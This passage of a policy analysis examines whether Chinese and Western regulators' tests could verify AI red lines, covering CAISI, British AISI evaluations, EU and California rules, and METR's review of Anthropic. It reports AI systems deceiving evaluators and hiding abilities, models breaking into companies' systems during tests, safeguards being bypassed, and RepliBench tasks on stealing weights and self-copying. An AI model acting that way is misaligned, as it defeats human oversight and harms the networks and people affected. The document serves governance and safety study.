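| Weapons of mass destruction | None by name; companies may include questions under terrorism or national security | TC260 told companies in 2024 to focus on biological and chemical weapons; DeepSeek's own policy covers chemical and biological risks |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | None by name; the security rules protect the model from attack | CAICT tests whether coding models write attack software; PACEbench tests attacks on networks; Framework 3.0 discusses autonomous attacks |
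| Deceiving designers or regulators | None; the item on inaccurate content concerns factual errors | Framework 3.0 describes models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities |

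## What American, British and European oversight bodies test

Chinese officials who received a clean report on an American model would want to know whether anyone had tested it for the abilities that the red lines forbid. Western testers look for such abilities much more directly than China's filing system does. But American federal law does not require developers to submit their models, and federal testers have stopped publishing their results. British testers publish more, though they too depend on the companies' cooperation. The European Union can compel companies to cooperate, but the companies produce most of the evidence it receives, and much of it stays confidential.

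### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. When the department named CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These correspond to two of the five Beijing red lines. The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

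CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

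Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find out what information a model can give even if the safeguards would normally block it. This makes CAISI's tests far more relevant to red lines than the Chinese question banks. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret knowledge about weapons.

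Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, argues that the American and Chinese governments have nonetheless adopted a similar tool. Both want to see powerful models early, because acting after release may be too late. But a Chinese company needs approval to launch a public chatbot, whereas an American company can decline to work with CAISI and launch anyway. CAISI can report alarming findings to the company and the rest of the government, but it cannot block the release. Carvao notes that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses that the companies then fixed, so the arrangement can work when a company wants help.

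A foreign government would struggle to use any of this as evidence, because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre also has no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

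It has continued to work on methods in public. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the centre. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much more people can do with AI than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a deadline of 22 February for comments. A Chinese biologist could therefore learn a lot about how Americans test for weapons risks, and even suggest improvements, without learning how any American model had scored.

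### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate review that deals only with hacking. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

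A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building falls into this category. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

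Officials finished the framework on time, at the start of August, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that the White House also gave no immediate details of how officials would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished more than a month later. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over it.

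Some of this secrecy is sensible, partly because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tasks. But if Washington cited the NSA's tests to assure Beijing that no American model had crossed the line on autonomous cyberattacks, Chinese officials could not see the tasks, the threshold or the scores. They would also know that the NSA spies on foreign networks and might well want the abilities it was testing for itself.

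Even Americans with no stake in that rivalry have criticised the arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on AI companies for funding. These centres could catch errors in the tests, but Beijing would trust their findings much less than Washington would, because the Pentagon would choose them.

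### Eighteen days offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government forced Anthropic to take two leading models offline. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

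The concern came from Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Lutnick's letter ended a scramble of about 24 hours. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Rasser writes that it remains unclear whether any third party had confirmed Amazon's findings.

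The legal basis was doubtful too. The government relied on export controls, which restrict what Americans may send or show to foreigners. Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone in Paris use a model on an American server counts as an export, because the software never leaves the United States. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

Washington had no formal power to license AI models, but it removed two of the best ones from the market over a weekend. Chinese officials could find this partly reassuring. If the American government learned that a company had crossed a red line and wanted to stop it, the lack of a licensing law would probably not delay it for long. The shutdown was also costly for a leading American company, which makes it harder to dismiss as staged.

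But the episode is poor evidence that American officials would discover a breach. In Rasser's account, they acted on one company's claims about another, without any trusted process for checking them. The restriction also depended on users' nationality rather than what they wanted to do, so it didn't cover an American planning a cyberattack. Such a user lost access only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Chinese officials may have seen the restriction less as enforcement of a safety rule than as another attempt to keep American technology from foreigners.

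Informal power also leaves few records. A rival could learn from a published licence refusal which model had failed and why, but after a private letter or phone call it might know only that something had happened, or nothing at all. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers, rules to protect it from industry and politicians, and a route to mutual recognition with American allies. Beijing might benefit too, because it would at least know which office to contact.

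### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. It gets access by agreement, mostly with American companies, and publishes detailed results for some of the models it tests.

In April 2026 the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on the model that Anthropic had considered too destabilising to release publicly. The main test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and was the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's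 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In a separate set of expert-level hacking challenges, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. No human defenders were trying to stop the model, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

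This is still the kind of evidence a verifier needs, because the institute described the task, the number of attempts and the limits of the test. A model that can take over a company's network without help, even a weakly defended one, is at least close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Rozen reports that in July, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

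A model that could complete such an attack a quarter of the time would have about a 6 per cent chance (0.75^10) of failing ten times in a row. A regulator could therefore run ten honest attempts, see no success and report a clean result for that model. Anyone reading a clean report needs to know how many attempts the testers made.

The institute has also tested for self-replication, which the Chinese filing standard does not cover. *RepliBench*, which its researchers released in April 2025, divides the problem into four parts: getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own parameters, copying itself onto new computers and staying there. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tried five models. For 15 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so for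 nine groups. It could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. The researchers concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of replicating itself. That conclusion is now far out of date, but testers in any country can still use the method.

### The European Union's duties on developers

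Unlike the American and British arrangements, the European Union's AI Act has legal force. Its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 had already passed this threshold in 2023. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

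The developer must then do four things:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The Act does not list the red lines, but a code of practice from July 2025 comes close to doing so. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, from loss of human control and from harmful manipulation. They also send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model's risks. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the law in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

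Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

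These duties apply to American companies that sell in Europe, which makes European evidence especially useful to China. If the AI Office tested an American model and found it safe, the finding would come from outside the American government. A Chinese sceptic could still object that the EU and the United States are allies, though they often disagree about technology rules. A more practical difficulty is that outsiders have limited access to the evidence. Companies send their full reports to the AI Office, which has to protect trade secrets, and the code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

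The EU AI Act also exempts the systems a rival government would fear most, those used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office would therefore never review an American model that served only the Pentagon. The Act also generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, although developers who have signed the code accept some duties before release.

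### What California makes companies disclose

The strongest disclosure rules in the United States come from states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition overlaps with the Beijing red lines more than anything in China's filing standard does.

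A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for these dangers and what it does when it finds them. With each new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. China's filing system does not cover such models.

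Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This is very close to the fifth Beijing red line, but developers can only report deception they notice.

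*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe the logic of California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that government bodies can check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. But SB 53 gives California no power to test models itself. Officials can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, study incident reports and hear from whistleblowers, whom the law protects. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, although a court finding that it had lied would hurt it much more by damaging its reputation.

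Companies may also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the cuts as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises a similar arrangement in the federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which drew on SB 53. A developer would write its own framework and report, and decide what to withhold under exceptions "broad enough to absorb almost anything". An annual audit would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan suggests that companies file the full version confidentially with a regulator, who could judge whether the cuts were fair.

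### How much rests on the companies' own evidence

CAISI and the British institute test only what AI developers agree to share, and most of what the public can read about a model's dangers comes from its maker. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or assessors they have chosen, but "entirely" is too strong given the two institutes' work.

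Anthropic has provided a good test of such evidence. It claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

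METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

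The doubt about detection matters most to a verifier. In an invented example, a Chinese official puts the chance of a serious hidden risk at 20 per cent. Even an honest company would report low risk 95 per cent of the time if the risk was low and, because its methods are weak, 70 per cent of the time if the risk was high. By Bayes' rule, a reassuring report lowers the official's estimate only to about 16 per cent.

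METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic may not last, either. A model too weak to do great harm is safe for now, whatever its aims, but developers are working hard to make models stronger, so each new model needs a new judgement. The omitted examples also show that a careful foreign reader of the public report could have become too confident in the monitoring. An outside review with access to the full version corrected that, which is an argument for such reviews and against relying on the published version alone.

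On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open whether these steps will later become law. ABC News reports that as of early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the steps. The audits could become useful evidence if the companies published them, but the accord clearly provides only for the board committees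 to read them.

Better disclosure would not solve every problem, because some red lines have no agreed test yet. Khan points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or self-improvement, and that even weapons and cyber risks lack agreed methods.

Chinese researchers see similar gaps around the world. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study left out military AI and was not meant to rank countries, so neither Beijing nor Washington can use it to show that its own regulators are better.

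### What the bills in Congress would change

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. If one passed, an American report that found no problems would be stronger evidence, because the agency behind it could have blocked the model.

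The proposals would produce different kinds of evidence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a rival could at least infer that a released model had passed an official review. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a dangerous model months before release, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a rival would find it harder to know what tests a model had passed.

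The new regulator would also need enough staff. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's proposal, which would require CAISI to test each leading model before release but let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An agency with a budget of $10 million might miss quite a few deadlines. A foreign government would then need to know whether a model was released because it passed or because the deadline had expired.

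### Each red line and the Western tests

| Beijing red line | Western test that bears on it | Compulsory? | Result published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Britain's RepliBench tests self-replication; the EU code covers loss of control; nobody has an agreed measure of self-improvement | British tests: no. EU risk assessment: yes, but the developer does it | RepliBench: yes. EU reports: summaries at most |
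| Power seeking | No agreed test; EU and Californian rules cover loss of control | Risk assessment and incident reporting: yes. A specific test: no | California: summaries of developers' assessments. EU: summaries at most |
| Weapons of mass destruction | CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks; EU and Californian rules require developers to assess weapons risks | CAISI: no. EU and California: yes, by the developer | CAISI: not at present. California: summaries, with cuts. EU: summaries at most |
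| Autonomous cyberattacks | The NSA's classified benchmark; CAISI's tests; Britain's simulated networks; developers' assessments under EU and Californian rules | Government tests in the US and Britain: no. EU and California: yes, by the developer | NSA: no. CAISI: not at present. Britain: for some models. Developers: summaries |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | No agreed test; California requires reports of some deceptive incidents; METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on misalignment | Californian incident reports: yes. METR's review: no | Californian incidents: anonymised annual totals from 2027. METR's review: yes, without some of the evidence |

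## Whether a regulator would expose its own government

A clean test result reassures a rival only if the rival would also have heard about a bad one. A regulator may be free to report that a company has crossed a red line, but unable to report that its own army has done so. Much of the dispute about indirect verification therefore depends on whether a verifier is more worried about breaches by companies or by the army.

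### Company breaches and state-ordered breaches

A government has its own reasons to stop a developer that secretly trains a dangerous model. It may also be willing to tell a rival about the breach, particularly once it has dealt with the problem.

If the government's defence ministry ordered the model, the civilian regulator may never hear of it. Even if the regulator does find out, an official who told a foreign government could go to prison, because the project is a state secret. The Soviet Union committed this kind of breach when it ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

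Civilian regulators in both countries may see little of military AI. CAISI's official mission concerns commercial systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Asia Society describes a separate military channel in China, in which local groups under the Central Military Commission look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. A model that reached the army this way might never go through a CAC filing.

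A government may also conceal a company's breach. If American testers found that a leading company's model crossed the red line on cyberattacks, the government could make the company fix it quietly. Telling Beijing would give a rival grounds for an accusation and damage the company's sales abroad. Chinese officials who found the same fault in a Chinese model would have the same reasons to keep quiet. A verifier therefore has to ask both whether the regulator would catch a company's breach and whether its government would then admit to it.

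### What a clean report is worth

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on the type of breach. Suppose a verifier is 80 per cent confident that a rival state is complying. A complying state gets a clean report 98 per cent of the time, and a false alarm otherwise. If v is the chance that a violating state also gets a clean report, Bayes' rule gives the verifier's confidence after receiving one:

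0.80 × 0.98 ÷ (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × v)

If violators get a clean report 90 per cent of the time, the verifier's confidence rises only to about 81 per cent, so the verifier has learned almost nothing from the report. If violators get one 20 per cent of the time, confidence rises to about 95 per cent.

A single value of v does not distinguish between the two kinds of breach. Suppose the 20 per cent risk consists of 15 points of company breach and 5 points of state-ordered breach. The regulator misses a fifth of the company breaches, leaving 3 points, and passes every state-ordered breach, leaving all 5. Confidence after the report is about 91 per cent, and the state-ordered share of the risk has risen from 25 per cent to about 63 per cent.

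| Assumption about violators | Points of risk that still produce a clean report (out of 20) | Confidence after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% get a clean report | 18 | 81% |
| 20% get a clean report | 4 | 95% |
| Regulator misses a fifth of company breaches and passes all state-ordered ones | 8 | 91% |
| Regulator catches every company breach but passes all state-ordered ones | 5 | 94% |
| Regulator misses a fifth of company breaches, its government hides half of those it catches, and all state-ordered ones pass | 14 | 85% |

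The last two rows suggest that a verifier should focus more on breaches the government orders or hides than on better tests of company models. Better tests could raise confidence from 91 to 94 per cent but no further, because they do nothing about state-ordered breaches. If the government hides half the company breaches that its regulator finds, confidence drops to 85 per cent even though the testing is unchanged.

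Two verifiers could also agree about how the regulator behaves and still disagree about how much its report shows. Suppose a second verifier reverses the split, putting 5 points on company breaches and 15 on state-ordered ones. The same clean report then leaves 16 points of risk, and confidence reaches only about 83 per cent. Supporters of national regulators and advocates of direct inspection can therefore each do the arithmetic correctly and reach different conclusions.

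### How regulators treat other public bodies

The assumption that a regulator lets every state-ordered breach pass is extreme, but research on ordinary regulation suggests that officials are more lenient with their own side. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how well publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States complied with the same environmental laws, and how regulators responded to violations.

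They give several reasons to expect leniency. A fine on a public body takes money from the same public that the regulator serves. A regulator can threaten to close a private firm, but the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to close the US Navy. Regulators may also depend on a public body's services or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants. If a regulator does impose a penalty, a public body is more likely than a firm to get courts or legislators to overturn it.

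Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports on data from more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9 per cent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance with clean air rules, and 20 per cent less likely to be fined when they broke them. Public water utilities were 29 per cent more likely than private ones to commit monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water as required. The last figure should worry an AI verifier most, because a test that was never done produces no result to report.

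Other gaps were small. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were only 1 per cent less likely to receive any punitive sanction, and the difference in formal action against water utilities was 3 per cent. American regulators clearly do act against public bodies, but most of these bodies provided ordinary local services and had no secret programme to protect. The study therefore probably understates how reluctant a regulator would be to expose a weapons project.

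A government can also change the rules for itself. Konisky and Teodoro recall that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, resisted environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative and court decisions, then got an exemption through legislation. If a government exempted its own AI project from a red line in the same way, its regulator could truthfully report that nobody had broken domestic law.

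### The CAC's place in the Party

The CAC is both a state regulator and an office of the Chinese Communist Party. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes it as one institution with two names. It writes rules and fines companies under its state name, and under its Party name it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A 2018 government notice listed it among the institutions directly under the Party's Central Committee.

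Zhuang Rongwen has led the CAC since 2018 and is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the commission above him. Asia Society therefore expects warnings about AI from the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly. This would help if a company committed the breach, since leaders who wanted to stop a reckless developer would soon know about it. But the CAC would have to accuse the leaders it answers to if it were to expose a state-ordered breach.

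The CAC's treatment of the ride-hailing company DiDi shows that it has considerable power over companies and explains little about how it uses it. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion by selling shares in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review. It stopped DiDi from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its apps. DigiChina notes that Chinese law did not require government approval for the share sale at the time. About a week after starting the review, the CAC proposed a rule that would require such reviews in future. A year later, it fined DiDi $1.2 billion.

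A regulator that can do this to one of China's best-known companies could surely stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. But the CAC withheld its full decision on national security grounds. An unnamed official listed many of DiDi's violations for journalists but didn't explain what had prompted the review. The CAC also reviewed two other companies around the same time and apparently finished without announcing the results. An American official who tried to learn about a red-line breach from the CAC could expect at least as much secrecy.

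The CAC discloses less about itself than ordinary Chinese ministries do. As of 2022, it had not published its organisational structure, its budget or the annual disclosure report that administrative agencies must produce. Without these, a foreign government can't easily tell who in the CAC handles AI, or whether they have the staff and money to do it well.

Some Western critics dismiss Chinese AI rules altogether because Xi and the Party can disregard them. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, accepts that this view has some basis but argues that the rules still change how Chinese companies build their products. The rules can therefore be good evidence of what a company has to do, even if they are poor evidence of what the leadership will allow itself.

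### CAISI's place in the Commerce Department

Chinese officials could raise a similar objection to CAISI, because it belongs to a department that promotes American business. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he said that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

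The statement made the centre the main point of contact for industry in the government. It also made the centre responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and for ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The centre kept these duties after it was renamed. If CAISI told China that an American model had crossed a red line, that might give foreign governments a reason to restrict the model, which is the kind of outcome CAISI is supposed to prevent.

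CAISI also depends on the companies it would be reporting. A company that expected its failures to reach Beijing could stop sharing its models. The CAC doesn't have this problem, because filing is compulsory for services offered to the public.

CAISI must also assess "adversary" AI systems, including any hidden backdoors in them. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Yet NIST features the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. A Chinese reader could conclude that the centre's job is to publicise problems in Chinese models and keep quiet about American ones. But the instruction may have had a more innocent purpose,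 since Asia Society describes it as a pause while officials carried out the new executive order.

The White House has also intervened in who runs the centre. In April 2026 it forced out the new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

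Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the centre might change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, and while better funding would help CAISI catch company breaches, closer political control would make it less likely to embarrass the administration.

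### The NSA and the weakened standard

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has approved a security standard that American spies had reportedly compromised. Encryption relies on random numbers that nobody else can guess, and in 2006 NIST released Dual EC, a method for generating them. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had designed a back door into an encryption algorithm so that it could copy internet users' keys, as Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists* (2014) reports.

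Few people used Dual EC because experts had long been suspicious of it. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that the greater damage was to NIST's reputation, because people had thought of NIST as an independent scientific agency. NIST withdrew its support for the method in April 2014.

Outside experts who examined the case found weaknesses in NIST's procedures. The agency's advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, urged it in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) to hire more specialists so that it could judge such questions for itself. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, as the law directed, but it had to be able to reject that advice. The case suggests that a regulator may mislead the world without lying, just by relying on a spy agency that knows more than it does.

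This is about as close to a precedent as a Chinese official could find. CAISI works with American intelligence agencies on testing methods, and under the June executive order the NSA now decides which models count as dangerously capable at hacking. If the NSA wanted to keep a model with a forbidden cyber ability for its own use, it could tell civilian testers that the model was harmless, and they might not know enough to disagree.

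The aftermath was more reassuring. NIST gave the outside experts the documents they asked for, and the committee praised its openness. One of the experts, Bart Preneel, was a professor in Belgium, so the review was not entirely American. But the review happened only because of a leak, which came seven years after NIST released the method.

MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow US surveillance. He adds that each government fears the other will use advanced models to attack its networks. Asia Society writes that close cooperation between American laboratories and their government can reinforce Beijing's view that the laboratories are becoming part of the national security state. If one of these companies committed a breach, Beijing might therefore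 think Washington had ordered it, even if Washington knew nothing about it.

### Courts, legislatures, the press and whistleblowers

Even if a regulator keeps quiet about a breach by its own government, other people may expose it. The United States has many more people who could expose a state-ordered breach. Snowden gave journalists secrets from inside the NSA, and former officials told the Associated Press about CAISI's new reporting line. But those officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests that some people inside are afraid to talk.

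Congress can demand answers from officials, as it has over CAISI's unpublished reports. Its intelligence committees can also receive secret briefings, but their members can't simply pass what they learn to the public, let alone to China.

American courts can order the government to release some documents, although the freedom of information law exempts properly classified ones. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under that law to see the government's framework for testing AI models, and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Anyone in Beijing could learn from this that the documents exist and that the White House is withholding them, but not what they contain.

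In China, far fewer people could expose the leadership. Local courts have been inconsistent about whether anyone can sue the cyberspace authorities. In 2019 a court held that the Harbin counterpart of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was not an administrative body subject to lawsuits. In 2020 Shanghai's counterpart appeared as a defendant and apparently did not contest that it could be sued. DigiChina found no case against the national CAC. China's highest court has also ruled that the disclosure rules generally do not cover information produced by Party organisations.

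The Chinese press is poorly placed to investigate the regulator, because the CAC itself licenses online news reporting. China's legislature works under the Party's leadership and does not investigate that leadership in public. In 2022, whistleblowers using the CAC's website could only report a breach of Party discipline or write to the director. Either option might help the leadership discover that a local official was protecting a dangerous company, but neither would help an engineer who wanted to report an order from the leadership.

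Suppose, in the earlier example, that reporters or whistleblowers would expose 40 per cent of state-ordered breaches. If a clean report arrives and nothing has leaked, 3 of the 5 points of state-ordered risk remain, and confidence rises from about 91 to about 93 per cent. Chinese officials can reasonably be somewhat more confident in American compliance when nothing leaks. American officials can infer much less from an absence of leaks in China, because the Chinese press would probably stay silent whether or not there had been a breach.

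The credit should still be small. A secret project with a few loyal staff may never leak, and a leak can take years, as it did with Dual EC. Laws that protect whistleblowers at AI companies, such as California's, mainly help expose breaches by companies. An employee who reveals a classified government project risks prosecution in the United States, as in China.

### China's civil nuclear regulators

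If an intermediary had to be independent, the CAC could probably never qualify. Chinese regulators face pressure from national leaders, local governments and powerful companies, and a treaty clause requiring them to be independent would not remove that pressure. An agreement that required independence would therefore either exclude China or falsely treat its regulators as independent.

Local governments can even hide breaches from Beijing. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect local industry. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. AI developers also bring a province investment and prestige, so local officials might help a favoured company manage its safety assessment. The CAC's approval process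 is partly vulnerable to this because provincial officials take part in it.

China's civil nuclear industry suggests that a regulator can be useful without being independent. The China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration both sit within ministries led by the Party, but they work alongside IAEA inspectors, and by most accounts the arrangement is a success. The Chinese bodies provide technical competence and access to the facilities, and the inspectors verify the information those bodies give them. For AI, negotiators could likewise ask whether the CAC's testers know their subject and keep records that outsiders can check, rather than whether the CAC is free of the Party.

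This standard would suit the American side too. Beijing is unlikely to persuade Washington to make CAISI independent of the White House, but it could ask for competent testers and test records that foreign experts can examine.

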